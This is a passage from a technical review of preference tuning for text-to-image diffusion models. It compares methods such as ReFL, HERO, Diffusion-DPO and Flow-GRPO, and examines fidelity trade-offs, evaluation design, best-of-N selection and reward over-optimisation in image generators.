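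*RealGen* (2025) introduces RealBench, a benchmark that measures only photorealism. It has 1,000 real photographs with captions, and scores generators with programs that detect AI-generated images and with side-by-side comparisons. The comparisons are the safer guide to what people see, because a detector may respond to traces that no viewer would notice.

### The trade-off in Lee and colleagues' study

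Lee and colleagues were the first to report clearly that preference tuning improved prompt adherence but reduced fidelity. Their dataset had roughly 27,500 labelled images, about 23,000 of which were available for training. They applied reward-weighted tuning to three collections of images, and measured FID on MS-COCO and average reward on their 120 test prompts.

| Pictures used for tuning | FID (lower is better) | Average reward |
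|---|---|---|
| None (the original generator) | 13.97 | 0.43 |
| Labelled pictures only | 26.59 | 0.69 |
| Labelled pictures and 16,000 unlabelled generated ones | 21.02 | 0.79 |
| All of these and 625,000 web images | 16.76 | 0.79 |

Tuning on the labelled pictures alone nearly doubled the FID while raising the reward by 0.26. The two additions to the training set reversed most of the FID increase and raised the reward further. So there was a trade-off between fidelity and reward for a given set of training pictures, but a better set improved both.

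The human votes on fidelity are less conclusive. At least seven of the nine raters judged the original generator's pictures to have higher fidelity on 18 of the 120 prompts (15%). The version tuned on everything got at least seven votes on 12 prompts (10%), and neither generator did on the other 90. A fair coin flipped 30 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 18 to 12 about a third of the time.

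In a second comparison, which gives stronger evidence, raters compared the tuned generator's pictures with pictures the reward model had selected from the original generator's output. The tuned generator won on prompt match by 20% to 10%, but the selected pictures won on fidelity by 20% to 3%, or about 24 prompts to 4. Lee and colleagues also saw some oversaturated pictures, duplicated objects and less variety for the same prompt.

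### Testing the explanations

Lee and colleagues offer three explanations for the loss of fidelity: they asked labellers mainly how well the images matched the prompt, the labelled data were narrow, and they used only a small set of pre-training images.

The results in the table fit the second explanation best. Tuning on the labelled pictures alone raised FID by 12.62, and adding the unlabelled pictures removed 5.57 of that, or 44%. The reward model scored the added pictures, so they required no new human judgements. This suggests that the generator had too few pictures to imitate, or pictures that were too similar, and not necessarily too few labels. The experiment doesn't separate quantity from variety, because the added pictures increased both.

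Adding the web images removed another 4.26 points, or 34%, of the increase in FID without changing the reward. The real images clearly helped, but Lee and colleagues only compared 625,000 with none, so they didn't test whether more would have helped further. Training on real images also improves FID almost by definition, because FID compares generated images with real ones, and no human raters judged the fidelity of the intermediate versions. The web images had also been filtered for attractiveness, so some of the remaining 2.79-point increase may reflect a shift from everyday photographs towards prettier ones, which isn't a defect.

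Every tuned version used the same labels, so the table can't show whether the labellers' question reduced fidelity. The question wasn't the only cause, since FID still varied from 16.76 to 26.59 across those versions, but it probably contributed. Lee and colleagues think the strong colours arose because similar pictures had received high marks in the training data. A labeller who judges only whether a dog is green has no reason to mark down an unnaturally bright green.

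Other experiments help to separate the effect of the question put to labellers from that of the tuning method. Xu and colleagues' labellers put fidelity ahead of prompt match, so their reward should have avoided the problem if the question were the main cause. But when they used this reward with Lee and colleagues' method, the tuned generator won only 39.5% of comparisons with the untuned one on real users' prompts. With the same reward, Xu and colleagues' own method, ReFL, won 58.8%. The raters judged overall quality, not fidelity alone, and Xu and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well, but the gap suggests that the tuning algorithm matters a great deal.

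*Generative diffusion models for agricultural AI* (2025) describes a similar trade-off with quality labels. The researchers tuned a generator of plant images on experts' preferences, again weighting pictures by reward. The reward rose substantially, but FID got worse. They suggest that part of the change may be beneficial, because the generator makes fewer poor pictures and more of the kind experts prefer. This is possible because a generator that concentrates on the pictures labellers like produces less variety, which raises FID even if every picture is flawless.

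FID can also get worse when fine-tuning uses no preference labels. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised FID from 40.13 to 71.41, which the paper attributes to a change of style. According to *ReGain* (2026), generators that learn a specific subject from generated pictures reproduce it less faithfully than those that learn from real ones, with oversaturated colours and harsh contrast. Lee and colleagues also trained on generated pictures and saw the same strong colours, so some of their loss of fidelity may have come from training the generator on its own output.

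A newer approach penalises changes in the output directly. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, point out that the usual KL penalty restricts the denoising steps, while developers want to preserve properties of the finished pictures. Their method adds a term to each picture's reward that depends on the other pictures the generator is making. One version lowers a picture's reward if it closely resembles the rest of its group.

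Compared with KL-tuned generators at the same task reward, the method increased diversity by up to 29% and reduced drift from the original generator by up to 12%. The rewards came from programs that check objects and legible text, so the losses it corrects don't depend on human labellers. The method uses the original generator as the standard, so it preserves that generator's faults along with its strengths. If developers use the Fréchet distance as the penalty, a low FID afterwards is no longer an independent check.

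### Learning from real photographs

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, argue that the pictures people compare are a source of the problem. Most preference datasets contain only generated pictures. If both pictures in a pair are flawed, the label shows which is better but not what a good picture would look like. Chen and colleagues give examples from Pick-a-Pic in which the preferred picture has obvious artefacts or unnatural colours.

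Comparisons between generated pictures can't teach a generator to remove a flaw that every picture shares. If all of its portraits have slightly plastic skin, both pictures in every pair have it, so it doesn't affect which one people choose. In a Bradley–Terry model, the flaw lowers both scores equally and cancels out. But comparisons can still teach realism when the pictures differ in how flawed they are. In the D3PO experiment with hands, people judged only generated pictures, and the share of normal hands rose considerably. Some of the hands were normal before tuning, so the labels could steer the generator towards them. Even when both hands are deformed, a preference for the less deformed one shows the direction of improvement.

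Chen and colleagues instead use photographs as the preferred pictures. They started with 25,096 professional photographs and kept the 10,475 most colourful. A program found the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an old version of Stable Diffusion redrew it, usually badly. The researchers discarded pairs of photograph and redrawn copy where the damage was slight, and kept the 512 pairs whose photographs had the highest PickScore. In each pair, the photograph counts as better than its damaged copy, so nobody has to label the pairs. Training first moves the generator towards the photographs in general, then applies Diffusion-DPO to the pairs.

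The table compares the result with Diffusion-DPO trained on 851,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. The scores are from DeQA, an automatic rating of image quality, and HPSv3.

| Training | Stable Diffusion 1.5: DeQA | Stable Diffusion 3.5: DeQA | Stable Diffusion 3.5: HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 | 4.09 | 10.03 |
| 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 3.78 | 3.96 | 10.79 |
| 512 pairs made from photographs | 3.96 | 4.26 | 12.77 |

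Tuning on the human-labelled pairs slightly raised the measured quality of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but lowered that of Stable Diffusion 3.5, even though the newer model's preference score went up. A likely reason is that many Pick-a-Pic pictures are better than the older model's output but worse than the newer model's. This supports a narrower version of Chen and colleagues' argument, that old comparisons can limit a generator that already makes better pictures than the ones compared.

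The HPSv3 gain may partly reflect the reward model's bias towards this kind of picture, because the photographs come from HPDv3, the dataset on which Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3. The method also still uses human labels indirectly, since PickScore was trained on people's choices between generated pictures. However, when Chen and colleagues left out all the selection steps, the older generator still scored 3.94 on DeQA, so the quality gain hardly depended on PickScore.

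Most of that gain came from the damaged copies. Training on the pairs alone raised DeQA from 3.70 to 3.93, while the first stage alone raised it to only 3.75. The pairs probably work well because the two pictures differ only in the damaged region, which makes it clear what the generator should avoid, but such a close match isn't essential. Replacing the damaged copy with a new picture generated from the photograph's caption worked about as well, at 4.00.

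Chen and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare images for 60 prompts, including 15 anime prompts. The majority preferred the team's version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 to the original on 11 of the anime prompts (73%) and to the Diffusion-DPO version on 9 (60%). Training on photographs evidently didn't make the generator worse at drawings, although 15 prompts is a small sample. Participants were asked which image they preferred, so the study doesn't measure realism.

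The strongest evidence against the case for real data comes from Chen and colleagues' own experiments. They repeated the procedure with popular AI-generated pictures from Civitai, a site for sharing such images, in place of the photographs. The resulting generator beat the one trained on photographs on all six automatic scores, including DeQA (4.01 against 3.96). At least for these scores, the quality of the examples seems to matter more than whether they are real. None of the six specifically measures realism, and four predict human preferences, so they may favour the polished look of popular AI art over the look of a photograph.

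## Whether the samples follow the reported preferences

A tuned generator has preference adherence if the labellers, or people like them, prefer its samples to those of the reference model. This is separate from prompt adherence. In *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), people tuned their own copies of Stable Diffusion on the prompt "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window". One person liked green scenery and another liked snow. A picture of green mountains behind a train window matches the prompt equally well for both people, but only the first person prefers it.

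The two goals can also conflict, as they did for the cat without horns. Hiranaka and colleagues tuned other copies on PickScore. This raised the share of pictures that met the requirements by 13 to 36 percentage points on three prompts, but on the train-window prompt the share fell from 41.2% to 37.5%. They suggest this is because people usually prefer a landscape without a window in the way. The drop could easily be chance, since each figure comes from about 200 pictures, but the lack of improvement fits their explanation.

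### Four tests

A developer can test whether the tuned samples follow the reported preferences in four ways. From weakest to strongest, the developer can show that the samples score higher on the training reward, that they score higher on a reward trained on other labels, that new people prefer them in a blind comparison, or that the people who supplied the original labels prefer them.

A higher training reward is circular evidence, because tuning raises that number whatever it measures. For the ideal tuned generator $p^*$, which multiplies each picture's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, the average reward obeys

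$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[r] = \operatorname{Var}_{p^*}(r) \ge 0.$$

Weakening the penalty therefore raises the average reward unless every picture gets the same score, even if the reward model was trained on random labels.

In *Generative diffusion models for agricultural AI*, a study of plant images, the average reward rose from 3.72 to 6.88, and the researchers took the statistical significance of the rise as confirmation that the images looked more realistic. But the significance test shows only that the optimiser raised the reward. The example images have fewer deformed leaves, which is better evidence, though a few examples can't show how often the leaves improve.

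A reward trained on other labels is useful because it makes different mistakes. Write the training reward as $r = u + e$, where $u$ is how much the labellers would really like a picture and $e$ is the reward model's error. Suppose that $u$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed over the reference model's pictures, each with variance 1. Ideal tuning then raises $r$ by $2/\beta$ on average but $u$ by only $1/\beta$, so half of the apparent gain is error. A second reward, $u + e'$, rises by

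$$\frac{1 + \operatorname{Cov}(e, e')}{\beta}.$$

If the two errors are unrelated, the second reward shows the true gain. If $e'$ also has variance 1 and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reward overstates the gain by 50%.

Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with prompts from Pick-a-Pic, then used HPSv2 to score its pictures for a different set of prompts. The tuned versions scored higher than the original. This is better evidence that the samples follow the reported preferences than a higher PickScore would be, but PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so they probably share some errors.

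People can notice faults that both reward models miss. In a blind study in *ToPO* (2026), 16 participants compared pictures from a preference-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL with pictures from the original. They chose the tuned version 66.0% of the time overall and 73.3% of the time for visual appeal. However, new judges may like a picture for reasons that have little to do with the labels. If they dislike it, the tuning may have failed, or their taste may differ from the labellers'.

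Asking the original labellers settles whether the samples follow their reported preferences, but not whether other people would agree. It is also harder to keep the test fair, because labellers who have judged hundreds of a generator's pictures during training may recognise its style.

### People's judgements of ReFL

In 2023, Xu and colleagues published an early comparison by human judges. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ReFL, which follows the gradient of their ImageReward model, and with three other methods that used the same reward model. These were Lee and colleagues' reward-weighted training; dataset filtering, which attaches the label "Weird image" to poor pictures in the training set; and RAFT, which repeatedly generates pictures and trains on those with the highest rewards.

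People then ranked the pictures from all the versions for each prompt, as the ImageReward labellers had done. Of the prompts, 466 came from real users and 90 were deliberately difficult ones from a benchmark. The table shows how often each version beat the untuned generator.

| Method | Real users' prompts | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
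| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| Reward-weighted training | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |

People preferred pictures from the ReFL-tuned generator to those from the untuned one in 58.8% of comparisons. If each real user's prompt produced one ranking, as the win counts suggest, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 64%. ReFL's advantage over dataset filtering is less certain, because it won only 52% of their direct comparisons.

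It is unclear how independent the judges were. Xu and colleagues say the evaluation follows the protocol of an earlier comparison in the same paper, where they ranked the pictures themselves. If they also ranked the pictures in this evaluation, they had a stake in the result.

### HERO and the labeller's own goal

In HERO, a single person supplies all the labels for one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then judges the result. Bringing labellers back to do this would be difficult for Pick-a-Pic, which had thousands of them.

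In each round, the generator makes 64 or 128 pictures for one prompt. The person marks each picture good or bad and chooses the best of the good ones. A small network then learns to turn each picture, in its compressed form $z$, into a list of numbers $E(z)$, so that the lists for good pictures are similar to the list for the best one and those for bad pictures are not. The reward is the cosine similarity to the best picture:

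$$R(z) = \frac{E(z)\cdot E(z_{\text{best}})}{\lVert E(z)\rVert\,\lVert E(z_{\text{best}})\rVert}$$

DDPO fine-tunes the generator on this reward. In the next round, about half of the pictures start from noise close to the noise that produced the best picture, and the rest start close to the noise that produced the good ones.

The reward gives the generator more information than the good-or-bad labels, because it also shows which good pictures come closest to the best. On a prompt about a narcissus, Hiranaka and colleagues found that 91% of pictures were successful with this reward, compared with 78% when good pictures counted as 1 and bad ones as 0.

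Three people tested HERO on four prompts that Stable Diffusion often gets wrong. Each worked with their own copy of the generator and gave 512 labels per prompt over eight rounds. Each then judged 64 pictures from each of four methods against written conditions for success. The methods were HERO, the original generator, the original with a longer prompt written by GPT-4, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few reference pictures. The PickScore results come from a separate test with 200 pictures per prompt.

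| Prompt | Main conditions for success | Original | Longer prompt | DreamBooth | PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | Right flower, colour, number and setting | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| A black cat sitting inside a cardboard box | One cat, a usable box, no body part passing through it | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 55.5% | 75.0% |
| A narcissus by a spring, with its reflection | The flower and not the mythological figure; a consistent reflection | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 61.5% | 91.2% |
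| Mountains viewed from a train window | A view from inside the train; no impossible rails | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 37.5% | 99.5% |

This is close to the strongest test, because the person who judged each copy was the only one whose labels had trained it. The preferences for green or snowy mountains also carried over to a new prompt about a hiker on a hill, though Hiranaka and colleagues show this only with example pictures.

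But the judges were checking whether pictures met conditions, most of them set by the researchers, rather than choosing the picture they liked best. Hiranaka and colleagues also don't report hiding from the judges which method made each picture. HERO's test pictures came from the last round of training, so they used the training prompt and started from noise near that of pictures the judge had already approved. The original generator didn't start from such noise, so part of HERO's lead may come from the choice of noise rather than the tuning. For the train window, a longer prompt did nearly as well without any labels.

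Hiranaka and colleagues trained a copy of the generator to avoid nudity using the single prompt "sexy", then tested it on the 14 suggestive prompts from the D3PO study. The share of safe pictures rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. The D3PO generator had trained on those 14 prompts, so HERO's result is better evidence than D3PO's that the labeller's standard carries over to other requests, although HERO again used the saved noise.

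The claim that HERO needs a quarter as many labels as D3PO comes from the prompt "1 hand". After 1,152 labels, 34.2% of the hands HERO generated were normal, meaning they had five fingers, including one thumb, in a possible pose. The original generator's figure was 11.9%. The D3PO paper reports 33.3% after 5,000 labels, 4.3 times as many.

Hiranaka and colleagues estimate that choosing the best picture also took about 10 seconds per round, as long as giving 20 good-or-bad labels. Counting that time raises HERO's total to the equivalent of about 1,332 labels and lowers the ratio to 3.8. A more serious problem is that they took D3PO's success rate from the D3PO paper, so different people judged the two sets of hands. HERO probably does use labels more efficiently, but the exact ratio depends on both groups having used the same standard for a normal hand. In both studies, about two-thirds of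 the hands were still wrong.

### Tuning or choosing among several pictures

HERO can only work if the original generator sometimes gets a prompt right, because the person needs good pictures to select. Hiranaka and colleagues say its aim is to make successes more common, not to produce pictures the original model never could. If tuning does only this, a user could get the same result by generating several pictures with the original model and keeping the best.

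Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to choose pictures from sets of 9, 25 or 64, and three annotators preferred these to randomly chosen pictures 77.1% of the time. A generator tuned on the same reward with ReFL won only 58.8% of comparisons with the untuned generator. The prompts and pictures differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that ReFL achieved only part of the improvement possible with the reward.

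*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared selection with tuning directly, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version of it tuned with Flow-GRPO. The reward came from a program that detects objects, counts, colours and positions, not from a model of human preferences, so the results are about prompt adherence. The 398 new test prompts included either harder combinations of familiar objects or objects that the reward program can't recognise.

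One picture from the tuned generator was correct for 68.0% of prompts, compared with 41.2% for the original. If every prompt had the same 41.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct picture among $N$ would be

$$1 - 0.588^N,$$

and three pictures would be more than enough to match the tuned generator. The actual number was 7.5, with a 95% interval of 5.9 to 10.0. It is higher because the original generator nearly always succeeds on some prompts and hardly ever on others, and extra attempts do little for either kind.

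These 7.5 pictures are enough only if the picker always finds a correct picture when there is one. When a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters chose among 16 pictures, its choice was correct for 58.8% of prompts. PickScore's choice was correct for 46.5%, about five percentage points better than a single random picture.

Two automatic judges produced these figures, and a picture counted as correct only if both accepted it. Bhatnagar also recruited three people, none of them an author, to mark statements about the pictures, such as "the laptop is left of the pizza", true or false without knowing which model had made each picture. In a test of whether the models were recognisable, one labeller identified the model correctly for only 20 of 48 pictures.

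The table shows how these people rated the selected picture from the original generator against one picture from the tuned generator. A negative number means the tuned generator was correct more often.

| How the original's picture was chosen | All 398 prompts | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, 16 pictures, first check | −5.5 points | +2.2 | −36.7 |
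| 8-billion-parameter model, 16 pictures, second check | −6.5 points | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter model, 16 pictures | −2.3 points | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person, up to 8 pictures | 0.0 points | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The benefit of tuning came almost entirely from prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. On these prompts, a person found a correct picture among eight from the original model 52% of the time, while a single picture from the tuned model was correct 92% of the time. On the other prompts, the first three pictures from the original model included a correct one about as often as a single picture from the tuned model was correct. Viewing several pictures for the same prompt in a row may have made people slightly more lenient toward the original model's pictures, but the difference on position prompts is far too large for that to explain.

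The automatic judges' errors show why a second reward can mislead. In the first check, one judge detected objects in much the same way as the training reward. It put the tuned generator 10.8 points ahead, about twice the 5.5-point lead that people found. Another judge, a vision-language model like the picker, put the pictures selected from the original generator 0.5 points ahead because it often accepted the picker's mistakes.

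Bhatnagar also looked for prompts that only one generator could solve. With up to 128 attempts per prompt, both solved 362 prompts and neither solved 13. Only the tuned generator solved 20, and only the original solved 3, though the labellers disagreed about a few of these cases. The original then got up to 1,024 attempts at those 20 prompts and solved ten. Eight of the ten it still failed combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza.

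Tuning therefore mostly made rare successes common. It isn't clear whether tuning produced anything the original model could never make, because a model with a success rate of about 0.3% could still fail all 1,024 attempts. The automatic judges may also have rejected some correct pictures before a person could check them. Still, most users would probably never see a picture that appears only once in a thousand attempts.

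Tuning raised the odds of a correct picture about sixfold on average, but the increase varied between prompts much more than chance could explain. With a reward of 1 for correct pictures and 0 for wrong ones, the ideal formula predicts that the odds rise by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, on every prompt. Bhatnagar also found, on 33 prompts with large gains, that using the tuned network for just the first 8 of 40 denoising steps kept 89% of the gain. Those steps set the layout, which would explain why tuning helped so much with positions.

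Selecting the best of many pictures from the original generator may not match tuning as easily when the reward comes from human preferences. Wang and Ying gave tuned and original generators up to 128 pictures per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one from each. On difficult prompts with several objects, a version tuned with Flow-GRPO scored 0.235 to the original's 0.180 with one picture, but 0.666 to 0.685 with 128. When they tuned on PickScore and tested with HPSv2, the tuned versions kept roughly the same lead however many pictures were generated. This suggests that preference tuning improved the best pictures as well as the typical ones. However, HPSv2 both selected and scored the pictures, so its errors could have produced some of the lead.

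### Designing a sound test

A sound test uses prompts that were not used in tuning, since the generator may have learned only what the labellers liked for a few requests. The judges should also be people other than the original labellers. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the human annotator was one of the paper's authors, and each comparison had only one label. Developers can also ask the original labellers whether the new samples match their preferences, but should report those answers separately.

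The judges shouldn't know which model made a picture. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) describes a careful procedure, although the reward in that study didn't come from human labels. Three annotators compared 400 pairs of pictures with the model's identity and the left-right order hidden. Both pictures in a pair started from the same random seed, which makes it less likely that one model wins by chance.

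Judges also need to be able to declare a tie, because a win rate alone doesn't show how often they had no preference. When 16 people compared tuned and untuned video generators for *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), they preferred the tuned one in 29.0% of comparisons and the untuned one in 17.0%, and saw no clear winner in 54.0%. Leaving out the ties gives the tuned generator a win rate of 63.0%, while counting each tie as half a win gives 56.0%.

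Combining votes can also hide how strongly people preferred the tuned pictures. Chen and colleagues counted a prompt as a win if most of their 18 participants preferred the tuned picture, so a 10–8 vote counted the same as a unanimous one. Reporting the individual votes as well would show the difference.

The untuned generator should get the same number of attempts as the tuned one, and the same method should be used to choose among them. Comparing the best of several tuned pictures with a single untuned one would credit tuning with the benefit of selection. If users normally see four pictures, comparing one from each generator isn't enough, because single pictures don't show how varied a generator's output is. Bhatnagar found that 32 pictures from the tuned generator were about as varied as 3.1 completely different ones, compared with 4.3 for the untuned generator. A tuned generator can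 therefore be preferred when each generator makes one picture and still give users less to choose from when each makes four.

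## When the reward rises and the images do not improve

A tuned generator can score higher on its training reward while people like its pictures less. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It happens because the reward model gives high scores to pictures that its own labellers would reject. If the labellers would have liked those pictures too, the reward model has copied their preferences correctly, and any problem comes from the labellers' biases.

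### Why tuning finds the errors

A reward model learns from images made by earlier generators. Fine-tuning then moves the new generator's samples away from those images and towards whatever scores highest, including any images the reward model overrates.

An invented example shows how a reward model can be almost perfect on the labelled pictures and useless later. Suppose pictures differ only in the strength of their colours, $s$, measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average. Labellers like stronger colours up to a point:

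$$u(s) = s - \tfrac{1}{4}s^2$$

The labellers' liking peaks at strength $s = 2$ and then falls. Only about 2% of the reference model's pictures go beyond that peak, so a straight line fits the labels well, and the best fit is $r(s) = s - \tfrac{1}{4}$. This line ranks two pictures as the labellers would whenever the pictures' strengths add up to less than 4, which is true of 99.8% of pairs from the reference model.

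Ideal tuning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ moves the average colour strength from 0 to $1/\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Average colour strength | Average reward | Average liking | New pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.2% |

As $\beta$ decreases, the reward keeps rising, but how much people like the pictures peaks at $\beta = 0.5$ and returns to its starting level at $\beta = 0.25$. Checking the reward against held-out labels on the reference model's pictures would not reveal the problem, because its accuracy on those pictures is still 99.8%.

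### What different rewards get wrong

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) compares how Janus-Pro, an open generator that builds pictures token by token, fails when tuned on different rewards. One reward was HPSv2, trained on human preferences. Two others measured only prompt adherence: Grounding DINO, a program that detects the requested objects, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPSv2 with the object detector. The runs lasted about 3,000 steps, but the HPSv2 run's scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

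Tuning on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, which became oversaturated and unrealistic. The generator's aesthetic scores rose, but it got the requested objects right less often. Tuning on the object detector or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and lower aesthetic and preference scores. Tuning on the combined reward improved results more steadily, but the pictures still looked saturated.

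All four runs also produced structural defects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with a clean and a defective picture for the same prompt. HPSv2 gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is no better than guessing, although it predicts 83.3% of labellers' choices on its own test set. The object detector and ORM gave both pictures the same score more than 70% of the time. LAION's aesthetic predictor tended to favour the defective picture, choosing the clean one only 42% of the time. DeQA, the quality score Chen and colleagues used in their work with photographs, chose the clean picture 51% of the time. ImageReward did best among the existing rewards, at 68%, perhaps because its labellers had to put fidelity ahead of the match to the prompt.

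Hong and colleagues then built ArtifactReward, a reward for this one fault, from about 200 labelled pictures. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. A program improved the question by collecting the model's mistakes, having a language model diagnose them and rewrite the question, and keeping the versions that worked best. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the 202 pairs, though that figure is too high if some of those pictures were also used to tune the question.

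The table shows how GPT-4o rated the realism of the tuned generators' pictures, with and without ArtifactReward added to the training reward.

| Training reward | Small model | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large model | Large, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
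| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Fine-tuning with HPSv2 alone as the reward made the small model's (1 billion parameters) images more realistic but the large model's (7 billion) less so. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that old comparisons helped an old generator and harmed a newer one.

ArtifactReward raised realism in every run, but the images lost some aesthetic appeal. For the large model tuned on HPSv2, the aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, where adding ArtifactReward to the combined reward raised the small model's score for perceived quality only from 0.448 to 0.449. AI models did all the rating, and a judge like GPT-4o may miss some of the same flaws as ArtifactReward, so the results are weaker evidence about what people would see.

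### Same labels, different failures

If two reward models learn from the same labels and fail in different ways, the labels alone can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues, who developed DiT-Reward, the reward model built from an image generator, made this comparison. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO twice, once on DiT-Reward and once on HPSv3. Both reward models had trained on the same mixture of preference data.

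The average DiT-Reward score rose from −0.94 to 5.06. By the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 6 between two pictures for one prompt predicts that 99.8% of labellers would prefer the higher-scoring one. The improvement was much smaller when two AI judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, rated pictures for 2,048 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5's score for the untuned generator was 7.29. Averaged over 18 checkpoints, its score rose to 7.41 in the DiT-Reward run but fell to 7.18 in the HPSv3 run. Gemini's score rose from 6.53 to 7.02 in the DiT-Reward run and to 6.61 in the HPSv3 run. In the DiT-Reward run, the reward kept rising after the judges' scores had peaked.

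Both runs had visibly failed by about step 1,020. Faces and objects became rigid and turned to face the viewer, invented details accumulated, and the images converged on a few styles and followed the prompt less closely. Training on HPSv3 also raised saturation and contrast, sometimes to the point of impossible colours and shapes, while training on DiT-Reward produced muted colours and faces the prompt had not asked for. The DiT-Reward run was slightly worse at following the prompt, by about 0.1 points on average.

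The labellers can't have wanted both stronger and duller colours for the same prompts, so at least one of these biases must come from the reward model. Yang and colleagues suggest that the two networks learned different things before they were trained on preferences. A network trained to generate pictures represents structure better, and one trained to answer questions about pictures follows text better. The models' different training losses may also have contributed. The source of the rigid frontal faces is less clear, because both runs produced them. The labellers may have favoured such faces, or both networks may have exaggerated a mild preference for them.

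### Penalties and early stopping

Both of these runs had a KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.01$. *AutoRubric-T2I* describes a run with the same penalty and HPSv3 as the reward. After 500 steps, the generator added a person when prompted for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. These runs show that a weak penalty doesn't prevent over-optimisation, but they don't show how long the penalty delays it.

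A stronger penalty would keep the samples closer to the labelled pictures, but it applies to changes that improve the images as well as those that damage them. In the invented example, $\beta = 1$ is safe, but average liking rises only two-thirds as far above zero as it could, and nobody could tell from the reward that 0.5 would be better.

Early stopping has the same difficulty. It needs a measure other than the training reward to decide when to stop, and it can only select the best checkpoint that training produces. Ban and colleagues tested this when they tuned FLUX.2-dev on their Arena preference reward alone. They checked the generator every 30 steps up to step 150 and kept the checkpoint that Gemini 3.5 Flash rated best. It won 50.7% of comparisons with the untuned generator, which is no clear improvement. With PickScore as the reward, the best checkpoint won only 46.1%. In both runs,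 the tuned generator was already losing to the original on prompt adherence, and it fell further behind as training went on.

### Combining rewards

Adding a second reward helps if the two make different mistakes. In Hong and colleagues' runs, training with HPSv2 and the object detector together produced more realistic pictures than training with either alone. But neither reward could detect a duplicated limb, so their sum couldn't either.

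Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, show how raising one reward can lower others. They tuned a generator only on CLIP's text-match score. By step 200, CLIP had risen by 3.4% and two preference rewards had hardly changed. By step 400, CLIP had risen by 7.3%, while the preference rewards had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. Tracking a second reward can therefore provide a warning, but in this run the preference rewards fell mostly after CLIP had made much of its gain.

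Ba and colleagues object that a weighted sum of rewards pushes every prompt towards the same target, even though some prompts allow higher scores than others. This objection is not fully convincing for the loss they criticise, which is a constant minus the weighted rewards. The constant drops out of the gradient, so the choice of target can't cause the problem. Still, such a loss keeps pushing the reward up on every prompt, however high it already is.

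Ba and colleagues' alternative sets a target for each prompt. They generate many pictures for it and keep those that no other picture beats on one reward without losing on another. Training then moves the scores of worse pictures towards the scores of this group, which the generator has already reached. Meanwhile, GPT-4o checks for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the program drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The researchers expect the most trouble from rewards that predict people's choices poorly. On their test data, CLIP predicted 60.3% of choices and the best reward predicted 88.5%.

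One paper reports that people preferred its method's pictures nearly 80% of the time. The method beat the baseline on all four rewards for 17.1% of pictures, 3.4 percentage points more than competing methods did. For the other 82.9%, at least one reward did not improve.

### Written rubrics

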